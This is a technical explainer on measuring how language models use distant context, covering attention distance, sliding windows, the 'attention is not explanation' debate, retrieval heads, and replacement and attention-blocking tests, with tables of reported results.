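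Larger heads add little memory in a windowed layer because it stores so few tokens. In InfiX-V1, a windowed layer stores 2,560 numbers per token and a full-attention layer stores 1,024, yet at a context of 256,000 tokens all 30 windowed layers together take up about 1% of the cache. Doubling the window from 512 to 1,024 tokens would enlarge the cache by about 1% at that context length, but by 44% at a context of 4,096 tokens. For a model that mainly handles very long texts, saving memory is a weak reason to choose a smaller window. The window's effects on computing time and on what the other layers learn may matter more.

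### A procedure for choosing and checking a window

The steps differ depending on whether the model already exists, because only a new model can adapt to its window from the start.

1. Decide what the model has to do and how long its texts will be. Calculate the cache for several windows at those lengths, and drop any that save too little to matter.
2. If a trained model is available, record a histogram of attention distances for each head, with sinks counted separately. Use it to find heads and layers that already attend almost entirely within a candidate window. Don't set the window from the mean.
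3. Apply the window to one group of layers at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. Start with the lowest layers, where Rae and Razavi found long memories least useful. Keep the first few tokens available, so that losing the sink doesn't look like losing content.
4. For a new model, train small versions with windows far apart in size, such as 128, 512 and 2,048. Keep some layers with access to the whole text, and change nothing else. Train at least one version twice to see how much scores vary by chance.
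5. Compare the versions on prediction error, ordinary tasks, and retrieval at distances just inside the window, just outside it and far beyond it. Include texts longer than those in training if users will have them. Report these results separately, because the best window for one may be the worst for another.
6. Repeat the comparison after any further training on longer texts, and include a larger window than before.

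## Whether attention to distant tokens means they are used

A head's average attention distance can overstate or understate how much the model uses distant tokens. A head may put most of its attention on distant tokens that contribute little to its output, because each attention weight multiplies a value vector that may be tiny. The head's output may also have little effect on later layers. The average can be short even when the head depends on distant text, if it attends far back for only a few queries.

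Oskin deliberately created a case in which a model attended to a distant passage but failed to retrieve the information in it. Mistral-7B had to find a seven-digit code in a long text. Oskin left the keys of the distant tokens unchanged but replaced their values with artificial ones computed outside the model. Between 70% and 99% of the attention to distant text still went to the passage with the code, but the model gave the code in none of 16 trials. When the model computed the passage's keys and values itself, it found the code in all 16.

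A short average attention distance can be just as misleading. In successful retrievals from 128,000 tokens of text, distant tokens received 6.7% of the attention on average, with a peak of 23.5% in layer 15. A window chosen to keep 90% of the attention could therefore exclude the passage that held the answer.

Attention can also look the same whether or not a model acts on a token. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model received an instruction not to write a certain word. When the model would very likely have written the word without the instruction, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention if the model disobeyed and 1.2% if it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so one decisive head could have behaved differently without changing them much.

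### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this problem before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then used a single attention layer to combine the results into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and answering questions.

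The first test checked whether the words with the most attention were also the most important. It estimated importance from the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and by deleting words one at a time. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For long film reviews, attention had a tau of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. For newsgroup posts, all the values were below 0.15. The two measures of importance agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

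Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the score by only 0.006. In a language model, shuffling would also change the attention distance, so if the prediction stayed the same, it could not have depended on the original distance.

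This may be partly because each word's vector already contained information about neighboring words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the tau between attention and gradient for long film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Vectors in a transformer also contain information about neighboring words after the first layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the experiment with altered weights. The network had learned to compute attention together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new attention weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many different weightings give the same yes-or-no answer. Finding one of them does not show that the network's own weights are arbitrary.

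They also tested whether the networks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. On newsgroup posts, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. This task barely needs attention, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights has little effect. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

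In their most informative experiment, they passed attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without seeing its neighbors. They compared the recurrent network's weights with equal weights, with weights that the simple model learned itself, and with weights from an adversary, a network trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. These are the simple model's F1 scores:

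| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Single review sentences | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped a different model on all four datasets, so they contained information about which words matter. The adversary's weights helped as much only on anemia records.

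The two papers are compatible. Attention tends to favor useful tokens, so it is a reasonable way to find tokens that a prediction might depend on, but showing that the prediction depends on a particular token requires changing or removing that token. Such tests matter even more for measuring distance in a transformer, because it has many attention layers and the networks in these papers had one.

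### Weighting attention by what it carries

A partial remedy is to count how much each token adds to the head's output, instead of only its weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the vector

α × f(x)

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the head has transformed it into the form that it adds to the output. In BERT, special marker tokens that had seemed dominant by weight alone contributed little by this measure.

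The same quantity can replace the plain weights in the average attention distance:

value-weighted distance = Σ α × length of f(x) × distance ÷ Σ α × length of f(x)

In the earlier example, "were" gives 0.6 of its attention to "dogs" (eight positions back), 0.3 to "bridge" (one position back) and 0.1 to itself. Suppose the transformed vector for "dogs" has a length of 0.1 and the other two have a length of 1. The contributions are then 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1, and weighting by them reduces the average distance from 5.1 tokens to (0.06 × 8 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 0.46 = 1.7.

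In a causal model, the shortcut of replacing values with token positions also works here, but each token needs two numbers, the length of f(x) and that length times the token's position. Dividing the second output by the first gives the average token position, weighted by contribution, and subtracting this from the query's position gives the value-weighted distance.

Value weighting greatly reduces the influence of attention sinks with small values, without needing a rule for which tokens to drop, but it does not measure whether tokens are used. Two tokens can add long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a later layer may not respond to a long vector's direction. A short vector can also determine the next token if it points in the right direction.

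### Heads that retrieve distant text

Another approach is to look for heads that attend to the right token at the right moment. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) did this with texts that hide one fact among irrelevant material. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the rule, a head gets credit at a step if three things hold:

- The model writes a token that belongs to the hidden answer.
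- The head's strongest attention goes to a copy of that same token.
- That copy is inside the hidden answer, not elsewhere in the text.

The head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens for which it gets credit. If an answer has seven tokens and the head attends most to the right token for five of them, its score is 5/7. The score does not depend on what the head does in the rest of the text, so a head with a short average attention distance can still score high.

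Models adapted from a common base, such as a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on long texts, used the same retrieval heads as the base model. The 2024 paper suggests that some methods for compressing stored context lose facts because they disrupt these heads. A developer who wants to shorten the windows of some heads could therefore measure retrieval scores in the base model and leave the windows of the highest-scoring heads unchanged.

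The score tests only for copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage or reasons about it. The score can also credit a head that attends to the right token when another head supplies the information.

#### Reader heads in ordinary novels

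Oskin looked for such heads in Mistral-7B without hiding any facts. Oskin took a simple forecaster that used word statistics to predict which token Mistral would rank first, and added a copying rule. If the current token had appeared before, the rule found the earlier occurrence that certain heads attended to and copied the token that followed it.

For example, the heads used "to tell the coach" in an earlier scene to complete "to pay the" with "coach". Oskin chose the 16 best heads on half of four novels and tested them on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. Thirteen of the 16 were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22. The table gives the gain in agreement with Mistral, in percentage points:

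| How the rule chose the earlier occurrence | One half | Other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| The latest one | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Attention of all 1,024 heads, without sinks | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 | 1.60 |

The best rule that used only the text added 0.96 points, and the reader heads added at least another 0.90. Their attention therefore carried information about Mistral's predictions that simple repetition did not. Summing attention over all heads lost at least half of the gain, which is a good reason not to judge long-range use from a layer or model average.

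The gains look small because the rule applied at only 10–20% of positions and the forecaster was already right at some of them. Where the reader heads were right and a text-only rule was wrong, the median distance to the earlier occurrence was 72 tokens in one test and 127 in the other. In a tenth of these cases, the distance was more than about 700 tokens in the first test and 870 in the second. Oskin did not disable the heads, so the result shows that their attention predicts what Mistral will write, not that its output depends on the heads.

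### Replacing the distant text

Replacing distant text is the strongest test that can accompany a span measurement, because it leaves the model unchanged. If a prediction gets worse when only one distant passage differs, the model was using something in that passage.

Early studies removed or altered the older text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) found that recurrent language models used about 200 tokens of context, but were sensitive to word order only within about the last 50. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that text more than 2,000 tokens back helped transformers predict only a small set of tokens, such as those they could copy from that text.

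Deleting text also shortens the input and may remove an attention sink. *Latest Exact Match Attention* avoids both problems by replacing a few tokens and leaving the rest in place. Its test uses pairs of tokens that are rare in the training data and occur twice in the same document, usually as part of a name or technical term. For instance, one document mentions a "Traffic Separation Scheme" twice, almost 14,000 tokens apart.

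The test measures the prediction loss on the pair's second token when the pair recurs. It then replaces every earlier occurrence of the pair with random tokens and measures the loss again. The increase in loss shows how much the earlier occurrences helped. The test makes each replacement in a separate copy of the text so one does not affect another. Sorting the pairs by distance shows how quickly the benefit fades.

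The main test excludes pairs of tokens whose first token appeared between the pair's two occurrences with a different continuation. A wider version includes these pairs, which are harder to predict because the model also has to choose between continuations. For example, if a text mentions "Jazz Pianists" and then "Jazz Exercises", a model that copies the latest continuation of "Jazz" will be wrong when "Jazz Pianist" comes up again. Such cases make up 72% of the wider set at the greatest distances, compared with 16% at distances below 128 tokens.

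The paper compares LEMA with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose running state has a fixed size. For pairs 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart, the earlier occurrence reduced the loss by these amounts:

| Model | Main set | Wider set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEMA | 2.1 nats | 0.9 nats |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.7 nats | 0.3 nats |

A reduction of 0.9 nats means the model typically gave the right token about 2.5 times as much probability, and a reduction of 0.3 nats means about 1.35 times as much. LEMA made more use of distant text, even though only Gated DeltaNet had extra training on texts of 16,000 tokens. An ordinary softmax transformer did better than both.

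The test measures the whole model's use of distant text, however the information travels. It detects this use even in Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention weights and therefore no average attention distance. In a transformer, a positive result does not show that a head attended directly to the earlier occurrence, because information can also pass through intermediate tokens.

Random tokens can disturb a model just by being out of place. A useful control would replace the same number of unrelated tokens at the same distance. If the loss rose by almost as much, the disturbance probably caused the original increase.

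#### Exact words and descriptions

The rare-pair test covers only repeated wording. A model that passes it may still fail to find a distant passage that is relevant but phrased differently. Oskin tested this by hiding codes in long texts and asking for them either by the word attached to the code or by a description that shared no content word with the passage. The question might say "pet", for example, where the passage says "cat". All models had full attention, and three similar codes served as distractors:

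| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Same word, far back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 95% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 89% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | 99% | 0% | 94% |

The models could understand the descriptions, since they nearly always found the code when it was close, but at long range they needed the word itself. Prompting the two smaller models to name the described thing before giving the code raised their success rates from 11% to 69% and from 16% to 75%. A claim that a model uses text 100,000 tokens back should therefore specify what kind of use the test required.

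### Why average loss can miss long-range use

Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from what comes shortly before them. Suppose one token in 500 depends on distant text, and removing that text raises the loss on that token by 3 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.006 nats, which is easy to overlook, although the model may now get a name or number wrong every time predicting it requires the distant text.

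*Latest Exact Match Attention* provides a clear case. The table compares its largest models on ordinary text and on a test that hides a seven-digit number in repeated filler, both at a length of about 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Average loss, in nats | Hidden number found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.470 | 39% |
| Softmax transformer | 2.476 | 100% |
| LEMA | 2.635 | 91% |

Gated DeltaNet had the lowest average loss but was by far the worst at finding the number. Training a smaller LEMA model on five times as much text improved its average loss but made it worse at using repeated rare pairs at every distance.

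Oskin found a similar mismatch within one model. Changing the positions at which Mistral-7B attended to distant keys raised its loss only from 2.186 to 2.194 nats, but halved the number of hidden codes it retrieved, from 14 to 7 out of 16.

It is better to measure loss on tokens that distant text should help predict. The rare-pair test selects these tokens by repetition. Selecting them with a reference model, as Qiao and colleagues did, can include uses of distant text other than copying, but the reference model must be able to use distant text itself.

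### Cutting off attention

A researcher can also leave the text unchanged and block attention to distant tokens, even in a single layer or head. This shows whether the model depends on a particular route for information from those tokens. The evidence is somewhat weaker than from replacing text, because the model was never trained with attention blocked in this way.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* used such cuts on its chains of assignments, for example "K = apple", "B = K" and "D = B". Each program contained two chains, so guessing between their values would be right half the time. Qwen3-8B, with the small set of extra weights trained for the task, got these shares right:

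| Attention that each line lost | 6-line chains | 8-line chains | 12-line chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the line it refers to, in layers 14–22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| To the corresponding line of the other chain, in the same layers | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| To the line it refers to, in layers 23–29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The attention connections to those lines were essential in layers 14–22 but made almost no difference in layers 23–29. An average attention distance for the later layers would still include any attention to those lines.

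Disabling heads gave a similar result. On 16-line programs with the two chains mixed together, accuracy was 65% without the eight heads that read furthest up the chain and 90% without eight random heads from the same layers. The test of reader heads in Mistral-7B lacks this kind of causal evidence, but the result here comes from a model with extra training for the task.

#### When longer attention is unnecessary

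The paper also trained small transformers from scratch, with different numbers of layers, and blocked all attention more than one step up the chain, counting steps in references rather than tokens. Among models trained on chains of up to eight lines, those that had learned to attend further back lost between 0.03 and 0.49 in accuracy on six-line chains, where 1 is perfect. The twelve-layer models lost nothing because they had learned to attend only one step back in each layer, passing information further along the chain over successive layers.

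Twelve-layer models can still need longer attention. When the training chains had up to 16 lines, every model that learned the task, including one with twelve layers, lost about half its accuracy on twelve-line chains. Whether the same design depends on long attention can therefore vary with what it had to learn.

#### Damage from the cut itself

Blocking attention can harm a model even if it did not need the blocked tokens. This harm can be estimated by blocking an equal number of random connections. With three chains, Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, could follow 12.7 lines after three passes. Blocking attention further up the same chain reduced this to 7.6 lines, while blocking as many random connections reduced it only to 11.7. Most of the loss therefore came from the missing information rather than from the blocking itself.

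The result also depends on how attention is blocked. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax makes the head's output smaller. Blocking the scores before the softmax makes the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one, and the freed attention may go to misleading tokens. In Ouro with two chains, blocking scores for a line's own chain left a reach of 8.4 lines. Blocking them for both chains left a reach of 10.6, because less attention could move to the wrong chain. When the weights were set to zero instead, blocking both chains did more harm than blocking one.

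A test that blocks attention beyond a set distance should still let the model attend to any attention sink. Running the test with both kinds of blocking, and with a random cut of the same size, makes it easier to tell the effect of losing information from damage caused by the blocking itself.

#### Which queries need access

The test has to cover the queries at which the model retrieves the information, and these may come well before the answer. Oskin let Mistral-7B see a distant passage containing a code only from a chosen point in the question onward, and placed similar codes elsewhere as distractors. The model answered correctly in 75 of 81 trials when the passage became visible just before the word that identified the code, and in none when it became visible just after that word.

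The model still needed the passage after reading the question. Every trial failed when Oskin removed the passage between the question and the model's writing of the digits. Blocking or measuring attention only at the final token would therefore miss part of the retrieval. The safest approach is to first block access to the passage throughout the question and answer, then narrow the block to find which queries matter.

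### Comparing tasks with and without distant access

The simplest test is to run the same tasks with full attention and then with only a window of recent tokens. This shows how much performance suffers without access to distant tokens, but it is the hardest test to interpret because so much changes at once.

Oskin did this with Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-text tasks, at a length of 128,000 tokens. The model kept the attention sink and the first 128 tokens of the text in addition to its window. Eight of the tasks ask it to find one or more hidden items:

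| Task | Full attention | Window of 24,576 | Window of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding hidden items, average of eight tasks | 81.7 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Following variables through a text | 82.2 | 24.4 | 14.2 |
| Answering questions, first set | 60.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Answering questions, second set | 37.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding the most frequent words | 74.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Finding common words in a list | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
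| Average of all 13 | 69.9 | 21.9 | 14.8 |

The larger window covers about 19% of the text and the smaller one about 6%. If the hidden items are spread evenly, a model that finds only those inside its window would score about 19 and 6, close to the actual scores of 16.6 and 6.0. Almost no useful information seems to have come from outside the windows, even though 32 layers with the smaller window have a nominal reach of about 262,000 tokens.

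The fall from 69.9 to 14.8 mostly reflects how many of the tasks require finding hidden items. The most frequent words in a text are also frequent in its last part, so losing the rest did not hurt performance on the frequent-words task. The second set of questions lost only 6 points, perhaps because the model could answer many of them without the text. The model failed the common-words task even with full attention, so that task cannot show whether access to distant tokens would help.

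#### Other reasons for a lower score

Limiting attention to a nearby window can hurt performance even on tasks that do not depend on text outside it. Oskin gave Mistral-7B two-step questions in which it had to get a word from a nearby sentence, then use that word to find a code far back in the text. At 32,000 tokens, the model produced the word in 95 of 100 cases with full attention but in only 75 with the window, although the sentence was inside it. Also giving the model the distant passage with the code did not help it produce the word (73 of 100), so the absence of that passage did not cause the drop.

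The position of the attention sink is one possible source of damage. With a million tokens of text, a windowed Mistral-7B did 0.58 nats worse and Llama-3.1-8B did 1.15 nats worse when the sink stayed at its true distance, far beyond any distance in training. Giving the sink a position within the trained range removed the damage in both models without adding any distant text.

Full attention can fail for similar reasons. Mistral-7B found none of 100 hidden codes at 128,000 tokens, four times the length it was trained for, with either full attention or a near window. The same model found all 100 when Oskin's method moved the relevant passages to positions within the trained range, so the equal scores don't show that distant text is useless to it. Comparing full attention with a near window is informative only at lengths where the model works properly with full attention.

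### Reading the span together with the tests

No single result is enough to interpret an average attention distance. These combinations assume that the researcher has used the same texts for every measurement and has kept the sinks available:

| Average attention distance | Test result | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long | Replacing distant text and blocking attention to it both make predictions worse | The model uses distant text, and direct attention is at least part of the route |
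| Long | Neither change matters, even for tokens that the model could copy from far back | The distant attention adds little on these texts, perhaps because it goes to sinks |
| Long or short | Replacing distant text matters, but blocking direct attention to it does not | The information arrives another way, such as through intermediate tokens or a running state |
| Short | Both changes matter for a small group of tokens | A few heads or queries need distant access, and a short window for every head would be risky |
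| Short | Neither change matters, and tasks that need distant text also fail with full attention | The model cannot use distant text in these tasks, whatever its window |
| Short | Neither change matters, and task scores stay high with a near window | A window is reasonable for these tasks, but other tasks may still need distant text |
| Long or short | Blocking attention matters, but replacing the text does not | The cut probably damaged the model, which a random cut of the same size can check |
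| Long or short | Average loss hardly changes, but retrieval gets much worse | Distant text matters for few tokens, and average loss is the wrong measure for them |
| Long or short | Task scores fall with a near window, and there are no other tests | Either the tasks need distant text or the window caused other damage |
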